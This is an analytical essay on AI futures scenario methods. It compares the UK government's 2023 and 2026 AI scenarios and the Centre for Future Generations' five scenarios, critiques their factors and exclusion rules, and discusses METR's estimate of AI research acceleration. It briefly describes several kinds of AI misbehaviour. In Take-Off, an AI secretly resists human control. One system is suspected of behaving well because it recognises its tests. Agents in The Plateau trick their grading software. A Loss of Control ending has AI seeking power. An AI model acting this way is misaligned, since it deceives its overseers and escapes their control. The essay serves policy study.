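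The two middle scenarios do less well on this test. Both have monopolies, several leading companies, a Western origin and a timeline of 20 to 40 years. Some overlap is reasonable, since one value can fit several futures. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, describes a 2025 clustering method by Yuri Calleo, Mario Bolzan and Simone Di Zio that lets an item belong to several clusters to different degrees. But a planner limited to four scenarios might prefer to replace one of these two with a less familiar one.

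Computers can search directly for varied sets of scenarios. *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* presents a method for finding the scenarios that differ most from one another. The paper applies the method to the storylines behind the UN climate panel's emissions scenarios and finds that a more varied set was possible. In *Scenario search*, Steinmann, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) use optimisation to look for sets that are diverse, plausible and comprehensive at once.

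Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) object in *Polyscene* that morphological analysis produces end states without the events that lead to them. Their program, from October 2026, starts with a description of the present and a list of possible events. It finds the outcomes that a believable chain of events can reach within a set number of steps and returns one scenario for each, without ranking them by likelihood. It also applies consistency rules throughout each story. In their example of an oil embargo, only a united cartel can keep the embargo going, so the program rejects any story in which the cartel splits while the embargo continues.

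They tested it on relations among six countries. Each of the 15 pairs of countries could be at war or at peace, which makes 2¹⁵ = 32,768 combinations. Starting from the situation on 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, the program found eight outcomes. Three wars broke out among these countries over the next five years, and each appeared at the end of one of the scenarios. In a second test, on shipping through the Suez Canal, the program found the blockage of March 2021 and the later diversion of ships from the Red Sea but missed the factory stoppages of January 2024. This is a weaker test than a forecast, because the researchers presumably wrote the rules after most of these events had happened.

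A program of this kind could expose a gap in the AI scenarios. In Emergence, governments begin an arms race before the sudden jump in capability, but the same values would also fit a story where the jump comes first and starts the race. A treaty to limit the race might prevent the danger in the first story but come too late in the second. Generating both stories would require rules for how an arms race begins and what a laboratory does after a breakthrough. Ånestrand's lists of effects would be a starting point, though there is no earlier AI arms race to test them against.

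## The UK government's scenarios for 2030, in two editions

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) also uses morphological analysis, but it starts from five factors instead of fourteen and gives each only two extreme values. The office, which advises the British government on science, did most of the work in 2023, dated the report January 2024 and published it in April 2025. It repeated the exercise in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published that June. Both editions look ahead to 2030, so readers can see how the office's choice of factors held up over three years of fast progress.

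### The 2023 edition

The office worked quickly because it wanted material for the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. The research and consultation ran from April to September that year, according to a companion paper, the Government Office for Science's *Future Risks of Frontier AI*. More than 70 experts from industry, universities and government contributed. They included Avin, Belfield and Korinek, so ideas from their own exercises may have influenced this one.

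The team first listed 27 uncertainties and then grouped them into five critical uncertainties:

- Capability: what AI systems can do, how general they are and how far they can act alone.
- Ownership, access and constraints: who controls the systems, who can use them, and whether chips, data or money are scarce.
- Safety: whether the systems behave as intended and whether people can understand and control them.
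- Level and distribution of use: how much people and businesses use AI, what they use it for, and how this affects jobs and education.
- Geopolitical context: how far countries cooperate, how much conflict there is, and how dependable supply chains are.

Developments that seemed fairly certain formed the background of every scenario. For example, the experts expected the best models to keep improving and a few companies to stay at or near the front.

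Two extremes for each of the five uncertainties gave 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each extreme against those of the other four uncertainties, 40 pairs in all, and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible, leaving 13. The check by Kilian and colleagues, by contrast, seems to have removed almost no combinations. Experts voted to help choose five varied and interesting scenarios from the 13. The team then scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high) to bring back some of the detail it had left out.

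| Uncertainty (2023) | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Global cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

In Unpredictable Advanced AI, open-source developers combine existing tools into powerful agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. In AI Disrupts the Workforce, large companies sell specialised systems and robots that replace workers. The "Wild West" scenario has many suppliers, including authoritarian states, and a lot of fraud. In Knife's Edge, a big company launches a service it calls AGI, and nobody can fully test it. In AI Disappoints, progress slows and investors leave.

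No scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, and the only one that reaches 3 has the least capable AI. The office deliberately left out largely favourable futures, so officials could not test a policy in a world with both very capable AI and close cooperation between countries.

A single score for use cannot show both how widely people use AI and what it does to their jobs. Knife's Edge has the highest score but few net job losses, because employers use AI to support their staff. AI Disrupts the Workforce has a middling score but serious unemployment.

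### What the public thought

The office also commissioned a research company, Thinks, to discuss the scenarios with 32 members of the public, each of whom attended two workshops. The participants put safety first and were willing to accept less capable AI in return. They preferred AI Disappoints because, as one put it, "society is still here, and jobs are still here". They saw job losses as inevitable and held government and regulators responsible for protecting jobs and making sure AI was safe.

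A group of 32 is too small to represent the country, and the scenarios were written to bring out risks. But participants had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw any scenario, so the scenarios do not fully explain their caution.

Some of them asked how the economy could grow if "a nation of unemployed people" had no money to spend. In the 2026 edition's Transformation Economy scenario, unemployment and falling wages reduce spending so much that they almost cancel the expected growth.

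### Six uncertainties in 2026

The 2026 edition has six critical uncertainties, each again with a scale from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale are the lowest and highest outcomes the office considered plausible for 2030.

| Critical uncertainty | Score of 1 | Score of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Progress slows; AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | Progress accelerates; AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental tasks |
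| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the best AI, and access is limited | Many compete, open and closed models are similarly capable, and everyone can afford them |
| Security | AI often evades control, and malicious use is severe | AI acts as intended, and harm is less frequent and less severe |
| Adoption | Regular use, but mainly in certain tasks and sectors and with little autonomy | AI is built into business and daily life and has a lot of autonomy |
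| Labour displacement | AI mainly supports workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers, with fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry leads to fragmentation and conflict | Competition continues, but nations agree on shared standards |

The Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) wrongly describes these scales as running from the least to the most unpredictable outcome. The scales measure what happens, not how predictable it is.

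After reviewers commented on the earlier list, the Government Office for Science separated labour displacement from adoption, which solves the problem with the old scores for use. It moved constraints, such as shortages of chips and data, from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability, because they affect capability more directly. It also renamed several uncertainties, so that "safety" became "security".

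The 2026 edition changed the content as well as the name, moving the level of misuse by criminals and hostile states from use to security. Scores for safety and security are therefore not strictly comparable between the 2023 and 2026 editions.

The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, worked on the 2026 edition with the office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It had a member on the project team, took part in the workshops and supplied evidence on how much freedom people give to AI. The institute had studied more than 1,000 public interfaces that let AI systems use outside tools and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. It found that new finance interfaces increasingly let AI act, for example by trading or transferring assets, while earlier ones had only let it read and analyse data.

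### Sorting the two lists

Most of the uncertainties are too broad to fit a single heading in the 2019 scheme, so the table divides up their contents.

| 2023 edition | 2026 edition | Development | Deployment | Landscape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Capability | Self-improvement; from 2026 also computing power, data and algorithms | What systems can do, and how generally | – |
| Ownership, access and constraints | Distribution and model access | Investment; in 2023 also chips and data | Who can use the systems | Number and nationality of leading developers |
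| Safety | Security | Alignment, control and interpretability | In 2023, AI's control over critical systems; from 2026, malicious use | – |
| Level and distribution of use | Adoption | – | Areas of use; in 2023 also misuse | Public opinion and effects on society |
| Part of "level and distribution of use" | Labour displacement | – | – | Jobs and wages |
| Geopolitical context | Global cooperation | – | – | International relations, conflict and supply chains |

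No uncertainty in either list belongs wholly to development or wholly to deployment. Even safety, in the 2023 list, covered how far people let AI run critical systems. Broad groups keep the number of scores small, which suits officials who are not AI specialists, but they can hide the reason for a score. Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the 2026 scenarios, both score 1 for capability. In Slow Burn, the limits of current designs and shortages of computing power and specialised data hold back progress, but businesses have all the computing power they need to use AI. In Open Frontier, a conflict has disrupted the supply of chips, and the shortage also limits the use of the best systems. Extra computing capacity in Britain would probably be worth more in Open Frontier, but the capability scores don't show this difference.

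### The five scenarios of 2026

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(The score of 3 for distribution in Slow Burn comes from the scenario itself. An annex to the same report gives it as 2.)

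In Slow Burn, businesses adopt AI about as gradually as they adopted electricity in the early twentieth century, and AI changes little. In Open Frontier, adoption is closer to the pace of the internet, and cheap open-weight models, many of them Chinese, help both small firms and criminals. In Augmented Growth, adoption matches the pace of smartphones, the economy booms and employment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, two American companies dominate, and AI replaces large numbers of office workers. In Take-Off, AI speeds up its own development, and the leading system secretly resists human control while running critical services.

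Four of the five scenarios are revisions of older ones. The office added the other, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. It also fills the gap in the 2023 set by combining fairly capable AI with a cooperation score of 5.

It replaced Unpredictable Advanced AI, whose main themes went into Take-Off. But the old scenario had top scores for capability and access and only 2 for use, while Take-Off has 2 for distribution and 4 for adoption. The new set therefore has no scenario in which anyone can run the most powerful AI, and none in which powerful AI exists but few people use it. The office acknowledges that legal, cultural and organisational barriers could keep adoption low even if capability is high. A department worried about either case would have to write its own scenario.

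Labour displacement depends partly on other factors, because more capable and more widely used AI can replace more people, but it still deserves its own score. For example, AI is equally capable in the Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios, but in Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and scarce computing power keep people involved in most tasks.

### What events had overtaken by December 2026

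AI Disappoints has matched events least well. In that scenario, AI still struggles with multi-step tasks in 2030 and needs close supervision. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, found that the best models could complete software tasks of about four minutes with 50% success in March 2024, and tasks of about 12 hours, 180 times as long, by February 2026. In the scenario, investors also abandon AI in 2025, but outside funding for AI companies grew by more than 200% that year.

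Its account of slow uptake by businesses has held up better. The Government Office for Science reports that only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms used it.

In the central event of the Knife's Edge scenario, a company announces AGI as 2030 approaches, and evaluators suspect that the system behaves well because it recognises their tests. Both happened with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026, earlier than in the scenario.

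Part of the Unpredictable Advanced AI scenario also came true. In the scenario, open-source agents hijack data and computers in the late 2020s. The agents that had targeted outside organisations by autumn 2026 instead belonged to OpenAI, whose best models are closed, so regulators who had prepared only for open-source developers would have been monitoring the wrong developers.

The "Wild West" scenario correctly predicted one early sign, that companies in authoritarian states would market cheap, capable AI around the world in 2025. In January of that year, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model trained for a fraction of what its Western competitors spent, and China has since taken the lead in open-weight models.

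In AI Disrupts the Workforce, specialised systems overtake general ones, but in reality general-purpose models stayed in the lead. The scenario also has robots and driverless vehicles replacing many workers, and people worrying less about threats to human survival. The 2026 edition instead expects the greatest disruption in jobs that people can do remotely, and one of its main findings is that AI could cause "potentially even existential harms" if governments do not intervene.

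These developments changed the values far more than the factors. The office kept most of its 2023 uncertainties but had to raise the bottom of the capability scale. In 2023 the low extreme was a system that only responded to requests under human supervision. In the 2026 edition, a score of 1 means AI that outperforms experts at software engineering and writes nearly all code. The 1 for AI Disappoints and the 1 for Slow Burn therefore represent very different technologies.

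### A Britain without new policy

Both editions assume that the British government introduces no new policies on AI before 2030, so that officials can use the scenarios to find out what a new policy would change. If a scenario already included a licensing law, for example, they could not use it to tell what difference the law made.

The assumption excludes domestic law from the scenarios, along with the reactions that normally lead to it. In Transformation Economy, there are large protests and AI has become the decisive political issue, but the government does nothing new. Ånestrand's chain of events, in which public anger leads to regulation that changes what laboratories do, would stop before regulation. The Government Office for Science itself called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030. The scenarios are therefore better for comparing policies than for predicting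 what Britain will be like.

The public workshops showed how artificial the omission is. For part of the discussion, the organisers replaced the uncertainty about ownership and access with one called "constraints", which included regulations and laws. Participants could not otherwise have discussed regulations and laws at that stage.

The scenarios can include action by other governments. In Take-Off, the United States controls access to the best systems and China nationalises its AI industry. Augmented Growth comes close to breaking the rule against including British policy, because its shared safety standards are set by allies that include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance to which the UK belongs. Signing up to such standards would be a British policy, so an official who wanted to test that decision would first have to remove it from the scenario.

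The assumption also becomes less accurate over time. In October 2026 the government announced measures to protect the country from increasingly powerful AI (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, 2026). Anyone testing a further policy should now add these measures to every scenario. Otherwise, they may credit the new policy with the effects of the existing measures.

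### Testing a retraining scheme

The 2023 edition named AI skills as a "low regret" area for policy, meaning one that would help in all five scenarios. Seaman, Bellamy and Radukic (2026) describe a government-backed project in which members of the public spent about 13.5 hours discussing AI skills and suggesting policies. A retraining scheme is therefore a realistic policy to test.

Suppose the government offers a six-month course in AI skills to every office worker who loses a job to AI, aiming for them to find work at similar pay within a year. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are useful scenarios for testing this policy because AI is equally capable in both, so any difference in the result must have another cause. The Government Office for Science suggests asking four questions about each scenario: what would help or hinder the policy, whether it would count as a success in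 2030, who would gain or lose, and what officials would need to change now.

In Augmented Growth, companies use AI mainly to produce more, and they need people to install it, check its work and direct teams of agents. Graduates of the course would probably find jobs, and the scheme would look like a success. However, many workers in this scenario cannot do their jobs when the AI fails. The scheme's main gap would be preparing people for this, so the course should also teach students to work without AI.

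In Transformation Economy, the same course prepares people for work that agents are taking over. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones, often at lower pay. The new jobs depend on manual skill, physical presence or human contact, or are in fields where the law forbids automation. Employers still want experts but have almost stopped recruiting beginners, such as people who have just finished a six-month course. The scheme would also be hard to fund, because income tax receipts are falling as more people need help.

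Some invented figures show how much the results could differ. Suppose 100,000 people take the course at £10,000 each, a total of £1 billion. In Augmented Growth, say that 70% would have found suitable work anyway and the course raises this to 85%. Then 15,000 more people find suitable work, at about £67,000 each. In Transformation Economy, the starting point is a 50% chance of finding any job, a figure that comes from the scenario itself. If the course raises this to 55%, 5,000 more people find a job, at £200,000 each. Even they may be taking jobs that other applicants would have got, because there are too few vacancies.

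The 50% is useful as a baseline because the scenario contains no new policy. If the scenario already included a retraining scheme, officials would have no figure for what would happen without one.

A better version of the scheme would let the courses change with the job market. It could begin with AI skills and, if desk jobs disappeared, switch to care or construction, where the office expects displaced workers to find jobs. Since those jobs pay less, the government might also have to top up wages for a time. Officials could start recording now how soon displaced workers find jobs and at what pay, which would give early warning of which scenario was closer. Entry-level hiring would be a weaker signal on its own, because it has already slowed relatively sharply and there is little firm evidence that AI is the cause.

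Whether the more expensive version is worth it depends partly on how likely Transformation Economy is. The office deliberately gives no probabilities, so a department would have to get a forecast elsewhere.

### How departments have used the scenarios

The Government Office for Science reports that the 2023 scenarios are in regular demand and that departments across government have used them to test policies. Its one detailed example is the Department of Health and Social Care, which adapted the 2026 set.

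The department stopped varying AI capability and assumed in every scenario that AI would be highly capable. It then redefined four of the other uncertainties for its own work. Access, for example, came to mean whether the health system has the infrastructure to use AI on a large scale, and global cooperation included whether Britain builds or buys its AI. Labour displacement was not among the four, but the department examined each scenario's effects on its workforce, patients, the care system and equality. It interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and people from the AI industry to check whether the scenarios were believable and complete, and revised them in response.

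The department chose Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off because all three have advanced AI. Their adoption scores are 4, 5 and 4, so the choice also removed most of the variation in adoption, although the department had meant to keep adoption open. It left out Slow Burn, the scenario in which public opposition discourages the use of AI in healthcare. Patients could refuse even a very capable system, and a health department might want to plan for that.

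## The Centre for Future Generations: from 25 factors to five scenarios

In July 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published five scenarios of advanced AI. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of each scenario year by year. In a separate account of its method, the Centre lists its factors, the threshold that decides the value of each, and its rules for discarding combinations, so readers can redo the arithmetic and see where the Centre relied on judgement instead.

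### Two filters

The team worked from August 2024 to April 2025 and wrote mainly for policymakers. It first filtered factors by "decision relevance", keeping a factor only if a change in it could alter an important decision, for example by redirecting billions in AI investment or reshaping an international agreement. Avin's question about Bob was much the same test, applied to the head of a laboratory instead of an official.

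The second filter, "causal independence", removed *upstream* factors, which mainly cause the factors a study has chosen to vary, and *downstream* factors, which mainly result from them. A shortage of chips is upstream because it slows AI research, while unemployment is downstream because it follows from what AI can do. The Centre wanted the remaining factors to be as independent of one another as possible, so that each would add something new to the scenarios.

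The Centre reports that 25 factors passed the first filter and nine passed the second. Its tables contain only 22 factors (nine core, ten upstream and three downstream), and it does not name the remaining three. Even 22 yes-or-no factors would produce 2²², or about 4.2 million, combinations, while nine produce 512.

### The nine core factors

Each core factor has two values, yes and no. The thresholds below are the Centre's, and the last column gives the closest match in Avin's 2019 scheme. FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs when it trains a model.

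| Core factor | What counts as "yes" | Place in the 2019 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Economically useful agents | Agents reliably plan and perform well-defined mental tasks of more than five steps, of a kind common in low- to average-paying jobs, and roughly match people on tests of such work | Deployment |
| Automated AI R&D | Agents can speed up the whole process of AI research and development at least threefold, whether or not anyone uses them for it | Development |
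| Guardrails against misuse | Safeguards on closed models and biological design tools prevent misuse that would kill over 1 million people, do over 100 billion in economic damage or change election outcomes by over 3% | Deployment |
| Scalable alignment | Developers know a method that keeps AI to their goals even when people can no longer judge its work accurately | Development |
| Narrow US lead over China | The leading American developer is less than one year ahead of the leading Chinese one | Landscape |
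| Clear front-runner | One developer is at least one year ahead of its competitors | Landscape |
| Powerful open-weight models | Anyone can download at least one model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP | Deployment |
| Escalating US–China rivalry | Both governments have launched big projects to win an AI race, for example by investing over $10 billion or nationalising companies | Landscape |
| Multilateral safety agreement | At least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, make binding rules that restrict the development of models above a certain threshold | Landscape |

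Numerical thresholds remove much of the vagueness that Ritchey found behind disagreements in such exercises. Two analysts may argue about whether AI is "transformative", but they can in principle agree on whether anyone has published a model above 10²⁷ FLOP. However, a small difference changes the answer if it crosses a threshold, while a large one that doesn't is ignored. An AI system that speeds up research 2.9 times is a "no", like one that does not speed it up at all.

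Two of the nine factors belong to development, three to deployment and four to the landscape. The four landscape factors concern which developers are ahead and how governments treat one another. None of the nine covers society, the economy or the environment. The Centre considered society and the economy but classed them as causes or effects of something else.

| Factor set aside | What would count as "yes" | Place in the 2019 scheme |
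|---|---|---|
| **Upstream** | | |
| Public backlash | Over 70% of people in the US, Europe and China want a complete end to AI development | Landscape (society) |
| Perceived AI consciousness | At least half of Americans see AI systems as conscious | Landscape (society) |
| Global economic crisis | An outside shock causes a worldwide recession | Landscape (economy) |
| 2024 US presidential election | (The result of the vote) | No heading |
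| Chip disruption through Taiwan | China invades, blockades or quarantines Taiwan, severely disrupting the supply of AI chips | Landscape (international relations) |
| Easier chip supply | Manufacturing no longer limits the number of AI chips | Development |
| Data wall breached | Developers obtain at least five times as much useful, high-quality text | Development |
| Company safety threshold crossed | A leading company passes a danger threshold in its own policy without the required safeguards | Development |
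| Sufficient information security | Leading companies can stop thieves other than states from stealing models and research secrets | Development |
| Discontinuous take-off | A developer goes from half-automated research to superintelligence in under a month | Development |
| **Downstream** | | |
| Quick uptake | More than 1 billion people use AI every week | Deployment |
| Job loss | AI raises US unemployment by at least 5 percentage points | Landscape (economy) |
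| Decisive strategic advantage | AI can undermine nuclear deterrence | Landscape (security) |

### From 512 combinations to 210

The Centre then looked for pairs and triplets of values that did not belong together, a form of the consistency check, and published four exclusion rules. It explains each rule in words and also gives the excluded values in notation, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. According to the notation, the rules discard every combination with:

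1. no scalable alignment and no automated AI R&D
2. a clear front-runner and a narrow US lead, but no multilateral agreement
3. powerful open-weight models and no adequate guardrails
4. an escalating US–China rivalry and no automated AI R&D

Since no factor appears in more than one of the following groups, anyone can count what is left by multiplying:

- Automated R&D, alignment and rivalry have eight combinations. If AI can automate research, the other two factors may take any values, which gives four. If it can't, rule 1 requires alignment and rule 4 forbids rivalry, which leaves one. The total is 5.
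- The front-runner, the US lead and the agreement also have eight combinations, and rule 2 removes one, leaving 7.
- Open-weight models and guardrails have four, and rule 3 removes one, leaving 3.
- No rule mentions useful agents, so both values remain, giving 2.

The rules leave 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations and discard 302, or 59%. That is far less than the 90% or more that Ritchey has seen such checks discard.

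The third rule has a more serious fault because its notation doesn't match its wording. The Centre says it wanted to keep futures in which people misuse open-weight models and drop those with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It chose this because misuse is more relevant to policy, not because it considers the harmless case unlikely. But the notation drops futures that have open-weight models and inadequate guardrails, which the Centre defines as guardrails that fail to prevent large-scale misuse. Following the notation would therefore remove the dangerous futures and keep the harmless ones.

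Both versions leave 210 combinations, because each removes one pair out of four, so the total doesn't reveal the error. But 5 × 7 × 2 = 70 of the combinations would differ. The Centre seems to have followed its wording rather than its notation, since one of its finished stories is about criminals who use an open-weight model. Reversing the notation would not completely fix the rule, because the guardrails factor covers closed models and biological design tools, and criminals can misuse an open-weight model however well other companies guard their closed ones.

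The second rule has a similar slip. The table of core factors defines a narrow US lead as less than one year, but the explanation of the rule says at least one year. Only the table's definition contradicts having a clear front-runner, because an American company that is a year ahead of everyone must also be a year ahead of China. The exception for an agreement makes sense, since an international consortium could be far ahead while American and Chinese companies stayed close together. However, the rule also excludes a future that is quite possible, in which a Chinese company leads the whole world by a year. The leading American developer would then be behind China, which, read literally, counts as a lead of less than a year. The rule therefore discards this future unless there is an agreement.

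The first rule is based on the idea that alignment matters less if AI cannot automate research. This is a good argument for treating "solved" and "unsolved" as one case. But as printed, the rule keeps only the futures in which someone has solved alignment, which is an odd requirement for worlds where progress has stalled.

The fourth rule assumes that governments will not race until AI can speed up research. The Centre thinks AI would otherwise be unlikely to become a top priority for national security. But the governments in its definition are pursuing a decisive advantage, and they might start spending because they expect automated research and want it first. Jedlička made the same point about the public, which may react to advanced AI before it arrives.

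The four rules allow a future in which AI can triple the speed of AI research but cannot reliably complete a six-step office task. A fifth rule excluding this might have helped. It would have cut the joint values of the factors for agents, research, alignment and rivalry from ten to six, leaving 6 × 7 × 3 = 126 combinations.

### From 210 combinations to ten endings

The team then used its judgement to sort the surviving combinations into groups that seemed to describe the same kind of world, and to decide which groups it had to include. It says it had no fixed number of scenarios in mind but wanted no more than ten, to avoid overwhelming readers.

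The arms race scenario shows how much this step removed. The team's typical case had automated research, a narrow US lead, no international agreement and rising rivalry. Rule 2 then excludes a clear front-runner. Alignment and useful agents can each be yes or no, and open-weight models and guardrails have three permitted pairs, so 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 of the 210 combinations fit. If a change in alignment or open-weight models would not alter what a policymaker should learn, the team put that variation into another story instead of giving it its own. The Centre accepts that this lost some finer distinctions. For example, a government might care a good deal whether the rivals had solved alignment, because that would affect how dangerous a victory by either side would be.

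Outside experts also changed the scenarios. The Centre invited people from universities, civil society and government, but no one directly affiliated with industry. The experts read a first draft in September 2024 and discussed it in November. The team had assumed that an arms race would lead to war, but reviewers suggested that the powers might instead settle into a long and tense rivalry, so the scenario now has an ending for each outcome. In response to the reviewers, the team also wrote more about how AI might affect the major economies.

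The Centre counts 20 experts but names 18, three of whom are its own senior fellows. The two unnamed experts may be from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. The Centre thanks it for contributing several experts, but nobody on the list represents it. The specialisms the Centre mentions are AI forecasting, Chinese AI governance, American national security and biological risks. Experts in these fields are well suited to checking the nine core factors, but less suited to noticing how the second filter had affected jobs and public opinion.

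The result was five scenarios with two endings each.

| Scenario | Main course of events | Endings | What separates the endings | How the Centre classed that factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows, and AI becomes useful in narrow areas | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem | Whether criminals get hold of capable open-weight agents | Core |
| Big AI | A few American companies sell capable agents and gain great power | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail | Whether Europe has a real alternative to those companies | Partly core (open-weight models) |
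| Diplomacy | Serious incidents push governments to cooperate on safety | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause | Whether the cooperation lasts | Core |
| Arms Race | The US and China back rival AI projects | Hot War; Multipolar World | Whether China invades Taiwan | Upstream |
| Take-off | AI fully automates AI research and becomes superintelligent | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control | Whether AI systems try to gather power for themselves | Core (alignment) |

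The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, the version for general readers, introduces the scenarios on only two axes: whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual, and whether one dominant actor or several competing ones develop the most advanced AI. These axes summarise the nine-factor work, but they fit some scenarios poorly. In Big AI, for example, power is concentrated, but five companies share it. Özcan and colleagues interpret the second axis more loosely, as how concentrated development is, and caution that neither axis is precisely defined and that the scenarios' positions are approximate. The axes also leave out the most important contrasts. A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem are both gradual and decentralised, but the first ends with AI as an everyday tool and the second with a wave of cybercrime.

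The Centre considered giving each scenario a probability but decided against it, because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, not about which was most likely. The probabilities of the ten endings could not have added up to 100% anyway, because the team selected scenarios partly for relevance and dropped futures it considered plausible in which open-weight models do no harm. For the same reason, the number of endings that share an outcome does not show how likely that outcome is. Open-weight models do a lot of damage in these scenarios partly because the third rule excluded the futures in which they do none.

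### What The Plateau assumes

Each scenario begins with a written list of assumptions. Those of The Plateau are:

- **Data:** AI companies have used up the good text on the internet, and artificial data is expensive and ineffective, so adding computing power brings smaller and smaller gains.
- **Agents:** AI handles narrow jobs well but makes basic mistakes and loses track in long ones. Agents in training also learn to trick the software that grades them.
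- **Adoption:** Businesses need years to fit AI into complicated work, because they have to adapt it, check its security and train staff.
- **Funding:** International tension and economic uncertainty make investors cautious, and money for huge new data centres dries up.

Under these assumptions, the fictional company FrontierAI takes a gamble in 2027. It uses five times more computing power than any public model has needed, hoping to build reliable agents. In A Bright Winter, the result is only slightly better than earlier models. AI shares collapse and many start-ups close, but people keep using cheap, familiar tools and have time to adapt to them.

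In Decentralised Mayhem, the gamble succeeds. Rivals hire away FrontierAI's researchers, and four months later an open-weight company, OmniAI, matches FrontierAI's system. OmniAI publishes its model with protections against harmful retraining, but a research group breaks them in December 2027. Criminals then use unrestricted copies for hacking and ransomware. After protests in several capitals, the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but they can't recall the copies already in circulation.

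Only the assumption about agents matches a core factor. The data wall was on the upstream list, as was economic crisis, which is close to the assumption about funding. Adoption was on the downstream list. These factors still appear in the scenarios, but the filter kept the team from varying them separately. In The Plateau, the data wall and the loss of funding occur together, so the scenario can't help a minister who wants to know what would happen if progress slowed but investors kept paying.

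### The case for and against the causal filter

Planners who vary both a cause and its effect can produce many combinations that lead to the same story. Chip shortages and the data wall matter to the Centre mostly because either could prevent automated research. Treating all three as separate factors would produce eight combinations, of which several would be contradictory and others would differ only in why research had stalled. It is simpler to vary automated research and let each writer choose a cause. Leaving the main danger out of the factors also lets it emerge from each story, whereas Kilian and colleagues fixed it at the start.

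This argument depends on telling causes from effects, and the Centre's own explanations show how hard that is. The Centre set public backlash aside because backlash would make a multilateral agreement more likely. But it kept guardrails as a core factor partly because misuse could make a treaty or an arms race more likely, which is the same kind of influence. The nine core factors also affect one another almost as much as the excluded ones affect them. For example, the Centre notes that an arms race could lead developers to neglect safety, and that a clear lead could give a company more time for alignment.

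Taiwan is even harder to classify. The Centre calls a Chinese move against the island upstream because it would disrupt chips and could intensify the arms race. In the same entry, it suggests that China might make such a move as a last resort for fear of falling behind in AI. In that case the race precedes the invasion, as it does in Hot War. None of the nine core factors directly describes the event that separates Hot War from Multipolar World.

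Some factors are both causes and effects because they belong to a feedback loop. In Diplomacy, job losses and frightening incidents make people anxious, and their anxiety pushes governments towards cooperation. The Centre lists job loss as downstream, public backlash as upstream and the agreement as a core factor, so the effect of one core factor becomes the cause of another. The Centre's threshold for a backlash is 70% majorities in favour of ending AI progress, but the public in Diplomacy influences governments with far less support than that.

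The filter is also awkward for the scenarios' intended users. A European government has little influence over whether AI becomes able to automate research, but it can support chip production or set security standards for laboratories, both of which are upstream factors. The state of the technology also doesn't determine its effects on its own. The Centre derived job loss largely from how independently AI can work, but two of the British government's scenarios for 2030 feature equally capable AI, and employment stays stable in one while many people lose their jobs in the other.

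In an essay on the project's main themes, the Centre for Future Generations argues that even existing AI will disrupt work, education and culture, and that people consistently pay too little attention to how strongly society might resist. It mentions strikes by Hollywood writers and actors, and warns that a backlash could delay beneficial uses of AI. These are reasons to vary public reaction deliberately, but the nine factors do not do so.

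On balance, the filter works well for finding a first set of clearly different worlds, but it is a poor guide to what a particular official should vary next. A labour ministry could keep the nine core values of The Agent Economy and write two versions, one with high unemployment and one with low. That would restore the missing factor for those who need it without returning to millions of combinations.

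### The threefold speed-up and METR's estimate

On the evidence available by late 2026, the threshold for useful agents looks the easiest to pass. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the company's Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR could measure. A task of more than five steps is modest by comparison, but the Centre also requires reliability, and a system that sometimes completes very long tasks may still fail at short ones.

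Automated AI R&D is the more important case, because two of the four exclusion rules depend on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best public evidence. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

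The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

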